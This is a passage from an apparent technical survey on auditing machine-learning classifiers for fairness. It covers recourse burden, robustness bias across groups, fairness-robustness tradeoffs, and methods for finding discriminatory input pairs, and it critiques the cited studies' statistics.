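The class of model made no significant difference, although the p-value of 0.058 is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to show that it doesn't matter. The search method did make a difference, with MOC producing gaps close to zero and What-If producing the largest. Cavus and Yardimci attribute this to What-If returning only existing records, which serves groups with few approved members badly. An auditor who used What-If alone might therefore blame the model for a disparity that comes from the search method.

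Reweighting gives some people more influence in training so that the groups' outcomes become more equal. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, it brought the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates closer to 1. But it raised the mean gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. With 20 features, as in German Credit, a gap of 0.0121 is equivalent to one extra change of category for every four people.

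Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighting moves the boundary into regions where the unprivileged group has few records, but they did not check this. The explanation may be simpler, because their gap averages over refused people only. If reweighting led the models to approve the unprivileged applicants closest to the boundary, those still refused would be further away on average, even if nobody had to do more than before. The expected recourse cost would show whether this happened, but they don't report it.

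Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes training examples near the boundary. It reduced the gaps in features changed and in overshoot, but those are the two measures on which the methods did not differ significantly. On the Adult dataset, it also made the models' true positive rate for women 1.6 to 1.8 times the rate for men, well outside the 0.80 to 1.25 range they treat as fair. Without it, the ratio was 0.91 to 0.93.

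### Noise that looks like disparity

The study used at most 50 refused people per group. On German Credit, the unprivileged group had 14 and the privileged group had 22. Other groups must also have had fewer than 50, since the total would otherwise have been about 3,900 counterfactuals instead of 3,357.

Setting negative gaps to zero makes small samples more misleading. Suppose two groups have the same burden, and individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 50 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01. Because negative differences count as zero, they can't cancel out the positive ones, and the average gap is about 0.004. With groups of 14 and 22, it is about 0.007, close to the 0.0076 that Cavus and Yardimci found before any intervention.

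This also affects the comparison of search methods. A method whose distances vary more will seem less fair, even if it treats the groups alike. And if one method finds changes half as long as another's for everyone, the gap between groups will also be half as large, even though the ratio between their distances is the same. Both effects would favour MOC, which looks for short changes, over What-If.

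The cut-off also discards any disparity that runs the other way. On FICO HELOC, people with a credit history of under 15 years were treated as the unprivileged group, but their acceptance rate before any intervention was 1.65 to 1.78 times that of the other group.

The p-values are probably too small as well. Cavus and Yardimci say they treated each dataset as one block, which gives five blocks. With three search methods, the Friedman statistic then can't exceed 5 × 2 = 10, but they report 11.09 for overshoot. With four alternatives the limit is 15, but they report 15.29 for distance. They must have used more blocks, perhaps one for each combination of dataset and model. Blocks from the same dataset would then share applicants, so they would provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

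### Why equal distance need not mean equal effort

Two people can be at the same distance from approval and still need very different amounts of effort to reach it. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of a college that tells every rejected student to retake a standardised test. Some students can pay for tutoring and several attempts, while others have neither the money nor the time. Similarly, staying in stable employment for another 24 months is much harder for someone whose industry offers only short contracts.

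The starting point matters too. Ustun and colleagues propose a cost that depends on how many people are already above a given level:

cost = log(share above the old level / share above the new level)

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income takes an effort of log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th takes log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69. A plain percentile measure would give 0.05 for both.

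The estimated effort depends on whose incomes are used to calculate the percentiles. If women earn less than men in the data, a woman at the 75th percentile of all incomes may be at the 90th among women. A rise of a few thousand pounds then looks moderate compared with the whole population but very hard compared with other women. The comparison with other women may be closer to what she faces if the barriers that hold down their pay also apply to her.

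The law or social pressure may also keep members of a group from getting certain jobs or qualifications, as Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out. If an auditor assumes that everyone can make every change, the search may give two people the same distance when only one of them can make the changes required.

A lender that keeps records of repeat applications can check its measure of effort against what refused applicants later did. If the measure gives two groups the same effort, but after two years 30% of one group and 10% of the other have made the recommended change, it is leaving out something that affects whether people make the change. The auditor would have to follow everyone who was refused, since people who found the change impossible may never apply again.

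### What to report

An auditor should first report how many refused people in each group have no recourse, because no average can include them. Suppose every refused member of one group can get approval with 1 unit of effort. In the other group, half can get it with 0.5 units and half can't get it by any permitted change. The second group seems better off if the auditor compares only burden.

A lack of recourse may come from a single feature. Ustun and colleagues traced it in one credit model to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest recording instead whether the person has defaulted recently, which would give people a way to overturn a refusal.

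For everyone else, the auditor should report:

- the number of people in each group, its acceptance rate and, where true labels exist, its true positive rate
- the median and spread of the distances as well as the burden
- the expected recourse cost and, where possible, the social burden
- the values for each group, including the worst-off, and not just the gap between them
- the difference between groups with its sign, and the ratio, so that readers can see which group is worse off and by what proportion
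- the results from at least two search methods
- the distance or cost measure, the features allowed to change, and whether the ranking of the groups survives a reasonable alternative

Every difference between groups also needs a confidence interval. If distances have a standard deviation of 0.05, samples of 50 people per group give a 95% interval of about ±0.02, and narrowing it to ±0.01 takes about 190 people per group. If the interval includes both zero and a gap large enough to matter, the sample was too small to tell whether the groups need equal effort.

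## Comparing how robust decisions are across groups

Applicants far from the model's decision boundary have to change more to get approved if they were refused, but are less likely to lose the loan over a small error in their records if they were approved. Averaging the distances of approved and refused applicants together can therefore hide large differences between groups. Suppose approved members of group A are 2 units from the boundary and refused members are 0.5 units from it, while in group B these distances are reversed. If each group has as many approvals as refusals, both averages are 1.25, even though group A's approvals are more secure and its refused members have less to change.

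Changing the model can also move the two distances in opposite directions. If the lender in the loan model raises the minimum score from 0 to 1, the distance for an applicant who scores −5 grows from 1 to 1.2, while the distance for an applicant who scores 5 shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

It also matters whether the decision was right:

| Decision | Effect of a long boundary distance |
|---|---|
| Correct approval | The applicant keeps her loan despite small errors in her record |
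| Wrong refusal | A qualified applicant has to make more effort |
| Correct refusal | The lender is harder to cheat, but the applicant has further to go honestly |
| Wrong approval | The applicant keeps a loan she probably can't repay |

### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, compare groups by how many of their correct decisions survive a given perturbation budget. For a group G and a budget τ, they define robustness bias as

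RB(G, τ) = |S(G, τ) − S(rest, τ)|

Here S(G, τ) is the share of the group's correctly classified members whose boundary distance is greater than τ, and S(rest, τ) is the same share among everyone outside the group.

Suppose a lender has correctly approved five people in each of two groups. Their distances are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 in group A, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 in group B. With a budget of 0.5, four of the five approvals in group A survive but only two of the five in group B, so the robustness bias is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Other budgets give other answers:

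| Budget | Group A survives | Group B survives | Robustness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An auditor could therefore hide the bias by choosing a very small or very large budget. It is better to set the budget in advance, based on the size of real errors, and to report results for other budgets too. The size of real errors may also differ between groups. If records are typically off by 0.3 in group A and by 0.5 in group B, all of A's approvals would remain approvals after an error typical for their group, compared with 40% of B's.

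Nanda and colleagues count all correct decisions together, which makes sense for their image tasks, where no class is more desirable than another. A lender's auditor should calculate the measure separately for correct approvals and correct refusals. As with burden, the auditor should also keep the sign of the difference. If the sign is dropped, robustness bias will average about 0.08 in samples of 50 people per group, even if the true survival rate for approvals is 60% in both groups.

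With only five people per group, the example can't establish that the groups differ. If the true survival rate for approvals were 60% in both groups, a gap of 0.4 or more would still appear about a third of the time. With 50 people per group and the same observed shares, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.22 to 0.58.

Search errors can also distort the comparison. If the search overestimated every distance in group B by 30%, the person at 0.4 would appear to be at 0.52, and the measured gap at a budget of 0.5 would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. Using both an attack and certificates shows how far off the measured gap could be. If they put group A's surviving share between 75% and 85% and group B's between 35% and 50%, the true gap is between 25 and 50 percentage points.

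### How accuracy gets into the survival curve

Nanda and colleagues draw a survival curve for each group to show all budgets at once. But each curve plots the correct decisions that survive as a share of all the group's members, including those the model got wrong, so it mixes robustness with accuracy.

Suppose the model is correct for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and 80% of the correct decisions in each group survive. The robustness bias is zero, but the curves are at 72% and 48%. Combining accuracy and robustness in one curve can also hide a bias. If 60% of A's correct decisions and 90% of B's survive, both curves are at 54%. The curve is still useful because it gives the share of people who get a decision that is both correct and stable, but an auditor should report accuracy next to it.

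Nanda and colleagues then reduce each curve to the area beneath it, and compare groups with

σ = (group's area − others' area) / others' area

The area under a survival curve equals the average distance, counting each misclassified person's distance as zero. If everyone in the example was correctly classified, the areas are 1.2 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so σ is +1 for group A and −0.5 for group B. This means σ compares average distances, although Nanda and colleagues had argued that counting safe decisions suits an attack better. A few people very far from the boundary can raise their group's σ while most of the group's decisions remain easy to flip.

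The printed formula adds up the other groups' curves, which would give each of five equally robust groups a σ of −0.75. Anyone reusing the formula can avoid this by pooling the members of the other groups instead.

### An early audit of image classifiers

Nanda and colleagues used σ to audit classifiers on five image datasets. Three came from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of animals and objects, sorted into 10, 20 or 100 classes. The other two, Adience and UTKFace, contain faces, and the models had to predict each person's age group. Nanda and colleagues call this task flawed and used it only to demonstrate the method.

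They examined 151 groups, defined by class, gender or race. For logistic regression they could calculate the distances exactly, so they could check their estimates. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks each agreed with the exact calculation about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 of the 151 groups. Randomised smoothing, which measures a modified model, agreed for 101, while guessing would have been right for about 75.

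The 26 mismatches for DeepFool are surprising, because its formula is exact for linear models. They suggest that the two calculations differed in some other way, so the 125 matches out of 151 are weak evidence of how accurate attacks are in general. On five neural networks, where no exact distances exist, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 cases, but both could be wrong in the same way.

130 of the 151 groups are CIFAR classes such as "cat" or "truck", so the agreement figures are mostly about kinds of object. Only a handful of the groups involve a protected attribute.

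On UTKFace, the models were less robust for faces labelled "black" and more robust for faces labelled "asian", whichever network was used. Logistic regression was also less robust for Black faces, but it showed no such bias against women, and only a slight one on Adience. Because mistakes count as zero distance in σ, lower accuracy on Black faces would have produced the same result as shorter distances. An auditor would have to calculate RB on the correct predictions alone to tell the two apart.

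Nanda and colleagues trace the bias partly to the data and partly to the model. Some groups were less robust in every network, while the robustness of others, such as people over 60, varied between networks. Five networks pre-trained on ImageNet showed bias after one pass through the face data, but a network trained from scratch did not. Nanda and colleagues conclude that pre-training introduces bias. However, the network trained from scratch was still close to guessing after one pass, so its decisions had little pattern in which bias could appear. A better test would compare the same design with and without ImageNet pre-training, after training both to the same accuracy.

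A later study suggests the opposite about race. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes attacks that altered photographs of ten public figures to make AI models mistake one person for another. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time between white celebrities and between South Asian ones, but no more than 29% of the time in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. The comparison covers only three Black, three white and two South Asian people, and differences in pose, angle, composition or skin tone could explain the result. The attacks also had to produce one particular wrong name, which is a different task from changing an age group in any direction. Neither study supports a general rule about whose faces are easier to attack, so each system needs its own test.

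### Output classes and protected groups

Much of the research on "robust fairness" compares output classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that a smoothed classifier, like adversarially trained models, made many errors on cats and dogs and relatively few on cars and ships. According to *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, adversarial training with a larger budget widens these differences. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proposes a training method that protects the weakest class.

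These results matter for safety, since a car's vision system might be robust on average but easy to fool about pedestrians. But equal robustness across classes, which are the answers a model can give, doesn't mean equal robustness across protected groups of people. Suppose a small error leaves 90% of correct approvals and 50% of correct refusals unchanged in group A, compared with 50% of correct approvals and 90% of correct refusals in group B. If the four sets are equally large, the average is 70% for approvals, for refusals and for each group. Yet correctly approved members of group B are five times as likely as those of group A to lose a loan through a small error.

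*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) describes the most recent tool for comparing classes. For each correctly classified image, the tool subtracts the probability the model assigns to the runner-up class from the probability it assigns to the correct class, then multiplies the result by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Misclassified images score zero. Averaging the scores within each class shows which classes are least robust, without running any adversarial attacks.

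Shah and colleagues applied it to 22 models built to resist attacks. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet models had a class with a score of 0.000. These scores could reflect poor accuracy more than poor robustness, because a class that the model nearly always misclassifies also scores about zero.

They also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from 0.11 for a model with an average score of 0.105 to 0.43 for one with an average of 0.488. But very low scores leave little room for a large gap, and the five most robust CIFAR-10 models are the most equal by the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. The model with the smallest gap was also worse for its weakest class, which scored 0.047, compared with 0.218 in the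 model with the largest gap.

For an ordinary model, the score is not a certified lower bound on boundary distance, although Shah and colleagues present it as one. The loan applicant at (0.35, 0) has a model output of 0.05 and a boundary distance of 0.01. If the model converts outputs to probabilities in the usual way, the probabilities are 51.25% for approval and 48.75% for refusal. The formula then gives a score of 1.25 × 0.025 = 0.031, about three times the true distance. The score would be a valid bound if the difference between the two probabilities changed by at most about 0.8 per unit of distance, but in the loan model it changes by up to 2.5.

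The method's calibration step, which rescales the probabilities, is also doubtful. It is supposed to raise the rank correlation between the scores and accuracy under attack from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, but the calibrated scores printed in the paper give only about 0.52. An auditor can use the scores to decide which classes to attack first, and could do the same with images grouped by protected attribute, but the results are not guarantees.

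### How a fairness repair can shorten distances

When an audit finds unequal treatment, the developer may retrain the model with a fairness constraint. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that this can make the model easier to fool. They prove it for a simple case with one feature, two equally large groups, and a constraint that both groups have the same error rate. Every member of one group belongs below the threshold and every member of the other above it, and the second group's values are more spread out.

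Suppose the narrow group is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide group on 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The formulas give a threshold of 0.24 for the fewest errors and −0.33 for equal error rates. The other values in the table are calculated from the two distributions.

| | Fewest errors | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, narrow group | 10.8% | 25.2% |
| Error rate, wide group | 35.2% | 25.2% |
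| Average distance, narrow group | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| Average distance, wide group | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Average distance, everyone | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Correct decisions that survive a budget of 0.4, narrow group | 90% | 81% |
| Correct decisions that survive a budget of 0.4, wide group | 88% | 91% |

Equalising the errors requires moving the threshold towards the centre of the narrow group, where many people are close together. The average distance falls, as Tran and colleagues prove it must in this setting, but the wide group's distance increases. This change creates a robustness bias of 10 percentage points where there was almost none. The threshold that minimises errors under an attack with a budget of 0.4 is 0.58, so improving robustness requires moving the threshold in the opposite direction from improving fairness.

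The proof assumes that group and class are the same. In lending, this would mean that everyone in one group should get a loan and nobody in the other should. In practice, both groups contain people who would repay and people who wouldn't, so the result shows only what can happen in an audit for discrimination.

Their experiments keep this assumption. On UTKFace, for example, the models predict ethnicity and the groups are the same ethnicities. As the fairness penalty increased, the average "distance" fell sharply, but this was measured as the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, so the drop may partly reflect lower confidence. Direct attacks, which give better evidence, overturned up to 9% more correct decisions in the fair models than in the ordinary ones.

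Tran and colleagues also propose capping the penalty for each mistake at 1 during training. Standard training penalises a mistake more heavily the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme cases can shift the boundary a long way. The cap reduced errors under attack. The published version, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reports that fair models trained this way also made fewer errors on unaltered images.

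Other researchers find that fairness and robustness can support each other. In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) attack a model's fairness by raising the scores of the advantaged group and lowering those of the disadvantaged group. On a set of celebrity photographs, a perturbation budget of 0.1 increased the gap in true positive rates between young and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. This is a worst case, since the attacker has to alter everyone's picture and push the two groups in opposite directions. Still, it shows that a small gap on unaltered data can be very fragile.

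Attacks on fairness and attacks on accuracy both lower the scores of qualified members of the disadvantaged group, so training against either one helps against the other. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) extend this argument in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* and report better robustness to both. The theory in the 2023 version links the groups through a bound that gets looser the further apart their members are, so the guarantee is weak when the groups differ a lot.

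These findings are compatible because they concern different repairs. Tran and colleagues' main result is about a fairness constraint without adversarial training, while Chai and Wang train models on attacked inputs.

### Adversarial training and a parity budget

Rivas and Frank tested both repairs together on real protected groups. Their models predicted who was a high earner in the Adult data without using sex as an input. The parity gap is the percentage of men predicted to be high earners minus the percentage of women. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a parity budget, which limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The limit was about 12 percentage points at the setting shown here.

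The table gives the results for logistic regression first and a small neural network second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. The attack had a budget of 0.3 standard deviations on six numerical features.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with parity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, no attack | 19.0 / 18.6 | 18.5 / 18.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 |
| Parity gap, under attack | 23.9 / 24.2 | 19.2 / 18.9 | 9.2 / 9.6 |
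| Balanced accuracy, no attack | 76.5% / 78.3% | 74.0% / 77.5% | 69.1% / 74.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 64.1% / 62.8% | 71.9% / 74.2% | 67.3% / 71.1% |
| Men's true positive rate minus women's, no attack | 12.2 / 8.0 | 17.3 / 8.7 | −3.0 / −8.7 |

The attack widened the ordinary models' parity gap between men and women by about 5 points. Adversarial training reduced that increase by 85.7% for logistic regression and 89.5% for the neural network, but left the original gap of over 18 points almost unchanged.

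The ordinary models also show why approvals and refusals need separate analysis. Under attack, the difference in true positive rates changed by less than 2 points, so high earners can't explain the wider parity gap. The attack must have pushed a larger share of low-earning men than of low-earning women over the threshold. In a loan decision, correct refusals of men would be easier to overturn, which would favour men who wanted to cheat.

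The parity budget halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. It also reversed which sex had the higher true positive rate. This can happen because about 31% of men in Adult are high earners, compared with about 11% of women. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of high earners and wrongly selects 10% of low earners of each sex. It predicts a high income for 25.5% of men and 15.5% of women, a gap of 10 points even though its error rates are the same for both. Narrowing that gap requires identifying a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, or wrongly selecting a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men.

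Most of the improvement in the parity gap came from making men worse off, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would miss. For logistic regression, the share of men predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0. The true positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women.

The parity budget did not make the models easier to fool. Attacks overturned 1.9% and 3.0% of the constrained models' correct decisions, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% after adversarial training alone. This doesn't refute Tran and colleagues, because Rivas and Frank didn't test a fairness constraint with ordinary training, and they equalised predictions instead of error rates. The success rates also combine men and women, so they can't be used to detect robustness bias between the two groups.

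The results come from one dataset and three training runs per setting. The reversal for logistic regression is uncertain because the difference of −3.0 points has a standard deviation of 4.4 across runs. The reversal is much clearer with the strictest budget, where the differences under attack were −19.9 and −22.5. The attacks were also mild. The training attack could reach only a third of its budget, and the final test used a single random start and did not change any categorical features.

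### When a repair makes recourse harder

Adversarial training usually works by moving the decision boundary away from the training data, which can make recourse harder. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) reports that, on every dataset tested, recourse from neural networks required larger changes as the training budget rose. With budgets above 0.2, the share of recommended changes that altered the decision fell to zero on average. Some of these failures may only mean that the search stopped too early, because robust models also make the search require more computation.

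The size of the problem depends on the training method. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, found that recourse costs hardly changed when the training budget was adaptive rather than fixed.

Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, try to control both kinds of distance during training. They add two terms to the usual training objective:

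λF · (gap in average distance between groups) + λR / (average distance of everyone)

The first term counts approved people as zero, so it reduces the gap in expected recourse cost. The second rewards long distances to make decisions robust, but it does this for refused people too, so a model can improve its robustness score by making every refusal harder to overturn. Applying the second term only to correct approvals would avoid this.

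Their measure of distance is also a shortcut. It uses the difference between the network's two raw outputs, which is quick to calculate but depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every number in the loan model doubles this difference without moving the boundary. Sharma, Gee and colleagues therefore checked the gap between groups again with distances measured on the inputs. An auditor should do the same for robustness.

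### Retesting the repaired model

After any repair, the auditor has to run a new search on the repaired model. Altered inputs that changed the old model's decisions may fail on the new one because its decision boundary has moved, even if other changes just as small would succeed. The new search should use the same people, distance and budgets, so that only the model differs between the two tests.

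However, a repair will change the set of correct decisions, which can make a good repair look bad. Suppose a group has 100 qualified applicants. The old model approves 80 of them, and 72 of those approvals (90%) survive changes within the budget. The new model treats these 80 people the same and also approves the other 20, but so narrowly that none of the new approvals survive. Now 72 of 100 approvals survive, so the group's robustness seems to fall from 90% to 72%, although nobody is worse off and 20 more people have a loan. Dividing by all qualified applicants instead gives 72% before and after, which correctly shows that the number of people with a secure approval hasn't changed. The auditor should report both shares, along with the number of qualified people the model still refuses and how far each of them is from approval.

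## Finding individuals and subgroups the model treats worse

Two groups can have the same average outcome even though a protected attribute decides the outcome for some of their members, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. To find the people affected, an auditor has to test individuals and then look for subgroups that nobody thought to compare.

### Freezing and freeing a protected attribute

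Sharma and colleagues search twice for a refused person's counterfactual, first with a protected attribute held fixed and then with it free to change. If a smaller change is enough for approval in the second search, they take this as evidence that the model treated the person unfairly. They tested 100 people from the Adult dataset and report results for three. Fitness is 1 divided by distance, so higher fitness means a smaller change is enough.

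| Person | Attribute | Fitness, frozen | Fitness, free | Distance, frozen | Distance, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Sex | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

CERTIFAI searches at random, so a rise in fitness when race is allowed to change does not prove that the model uses race. The second run may have found a closer counterfactual by chance. The auditor can check this by restoring the person's original race in that counterfactual and seeing whether the model refuses again. A search that always found the nearest counterfactual would not need this check, because if the model still approved the record with the original race, the first run would have found it.

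The size of the rise in fitness depends on how much distance the auditor assigns to changing the attribute. Suppose the lender's model adds 2 points to every man's score. A woman at (0, 1) scores −5, so her distance with sex frozen is 1. Changing her sex would supply 2 of the 5 points she needs, and the other 3 would take a distance of 0.6. If changing sex adds 0.1, the total distance is 0.7 and her fitness rises from 1 to 1.43. If it adds 0.5, the total is 1.1, so the search leaves her sex unchanged and her fitness stays at 1, although the model penalises her just as much.

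Sharma and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat the third person's unchanged fitness as evidence of fair treatment. It is better not to count a change in the protected attribute toward the distance. The woman's distance then falls from 1 to 0.6, and the 0.4 difference is the extra effort she must make under the model because of her sex.

A simpler test that changes only the protected attribute would miss this woman, because a man with the same finances scores −3 and the model refuses him too.

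### A logical test for biased decisions

Testing protected features one at a time can miss a biased decision. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, would change it. They define a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of features that guarantees it, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

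Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich town. The sufficient reasons for admitting him are {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich town}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Changing only his sex or only his home town would not change the decision, because the other feature would still get him admitted. But the college would refuse a woman from a poor town with the same grades and exam result.

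Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her sufficient reasons are {good grades, passed exam} and {good grades, rich town}. The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased. But the second proves that the classifier is biased. Good grades are enough for applicants from a rich town but not always for others, so some applicant with good grades would be admitted if she came from a rich town and rejected if she came from a poor one. At this college, that is true of any woman with good grades who failed the exam.

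The test requires all the sufficient reasons. If an auditor found only the second of Lisa's, her admission would wrongly seem biased. Darwiche and Hirth translate the classifier into a logical circuit, then derive a formula that covers every reason without listing each one, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the method to describe all of a classifier's biased decisions at once. At this college, those are the decisions about applicants with good grades who failed the exam. But researchers can translate only some kinds of classifier this way, so for most large models the auditor has to search for examples instead.

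### Searching for discriminatory pairs

A discriminatory pair is two records that differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions. There are usually too many possible records to test them all. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible records, and testing all of them for the largest dataset would take about 130 years at a million records per second.

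Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, describe a tool called Aequitas that concentrates the search where it has already found pairs:

1. Generate records at random and run the model on each with every value of the protected attribute. Keep the records for which the decision changes.
2. Take a kept record, move one unprotected feature up or down by one unit, and test it again in the same way.
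3. If the new record is also discriminatory, make that feature and that direction slightly more likely to come up next time. If it isn't, make the direction less likely.
4. Repeat from step 2, starting from the altered record.

This works because models usually give similar records similar scores, so discriminatory pairs tend to lie close together. Udeshi and colleagues tested six models that predicted income from US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the percentage of generated records that were discriminatory.

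| Model | Random search | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Combination of tree and forest | 8.23% | 37.90% |

The percentages for Aequitas measure how well the search worked, not how often the models discriminate. Random search estimates that better, at least among all possible records. From larger random samples, Udeshi and colleagues estimated that the model designed to be fair discriminated on 3.86% of records and the ordinary one on 0.33%. A developer who has trained a model to be fair should therefore still test it for discrimination against individuals.

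A random search that finds no discriminatory records also gives the auditor an upper bound on how common they are. If 1% of all records were discriminatory, a random sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. After a clean sample of that size, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%, but much rarer cases may still exist.

### Using the gradient to find pairs

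Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, use the gradient to speed up the search on neural networks. An ordinary attack pushes one record across the decision boundary, but the version with the other sex may cross too. To produce a pair, the search has to leave one version on each side of the boundary.

The loan model that gives men 2 extra points shows the difference. A woman and a man at (0, 1) score −5 and −3, so the model refuses both. With one more unit of income, they score −2 and 0, and the model approves only the man. With a second extra unit, they score 1 and 3, and the model approves both.

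Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, set out the steps in full:

1. Take a real record and find the version with a different protected value whose score differs most from the original's.
2. Calculate the gradient for both versions. Wherever the two gradients agree on the direction for an unprotected feature, move that feature one unit in that direction.
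3. Move any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and test for a discriminatory pair. Try up to ten times.
4. Starting from each pair found, make random one-unit changes, mostly to the features that affect the scores least, so that the two decisions are likely to stay different.

Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, an average of 40.89% of the distinct records the method generated were discriminatory, compared with 18.22% for Aequitas. The method also found 6 to 43 times as many discriminatory records as Aequitas did.

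The published algorithm checks for discrimination by changing one protected attribute at a time, so it would miss Bob. This didn't affect the six tests, because each involved only one protected attribute, but an auditor testing several should try every combination of their values.

### What a large number of pairs means

The number of discriminatory records a method finds depends heavily on how long the search runs and how many variations it tries, so it is not a count of victims. For sex in the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues found 47,644 such records. But the first stage of their search, starting from 1,000 real records, produced only 334, so the total amounts to about 140 variations of each. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, ran the same method for an hour on a similar network and found 11,540.

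It can also depend on a flaw in the model unrelated to discrimination. Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for their network on German Credit, while the models of Pawelczyk and colleagues classified only 71% or 72% of applicants correctly. The network had probably memorised its 600 records, so its discriminatory pairs may be of little use to an auditor.

Many of the generated records could not belong to a real person. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the search starts with a person who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is unknown. It changes five features, so that the working week becomes 41 hours and the country becomes the last one on the list, because the code for "unknown" was above the permitted range. The method stores categories as numbers, so a one-unit step can turn one occupation into an unrelated one. Checking each feature's range doesn't rule out impossible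 combinations, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a search may generate a record of a 10-year-old with a loan.

An impossible pair still proves that the model uses the protected attribute, but it doesn't show that this harms any real applicant. Xiao and colleagues therefore search inside a generative model to get more realistic records. They approximate the decision boundary there with a flat surface, move each random code onto it in a single step, and also try a point on each side. They then decode these points into records and change the protected attribute. On neural networks, the method found almost 150,000 discriminatory records per test on average.

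They also scored how closely the generated records matched real data, and their method always scored above 80%. But the score compares whole collections of records, so a high-scoring collection can still contain some impossible records. Changing the protected attribute can also create impossible records. For example, changing a married man's sex in the Adult data produces a record of a female husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) deals with this by also updating the features that depend on the protected attribute.

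The easiest way to avoid using invented people is to change the protected attribute in the records of real applicants. If this changes the decision for 300 of 10,000 applicants, the outcome depended on the protected attribute for 3% of them. An auditor should report this percentage before any count of generated pairs.

### Proving that no pair exists

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, give a solver two copies of a neural network whose inputs have the same unprotected features but different protected ones. The solver either finds a pair of such inputs with clearly different outputs or, unlike a search, proves that none exists. The proof covers every possible record, whereas a robustness certificate covers only the area around one input.

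When the solver finds a pair, the tool HyFair searches nearby for worse cases. It tries every combination of protected values for the same person, divides the range of possible predictions into bands, and counts how many bands the predictions fall into. On one Adult network with 90 combinations of protected values, the highest count was 19, and on average about 4 of the 2,245 cases found were that extreme. An auditor could look at those first. But the count doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. Predictions of 10% and 90% fall into only two bands, while predictions of 45%, 50% and 55% could fall into three.

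### Deciding who counts as similar

Discriminatory pairs cover only people whose unprotected features are identical, but an auditor may also want to treat people as similar when their incomes differ by £100. Searches for pairs also usually establish that discriminatory cases exist, not whether differences between groups are statistically significant, as *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out.

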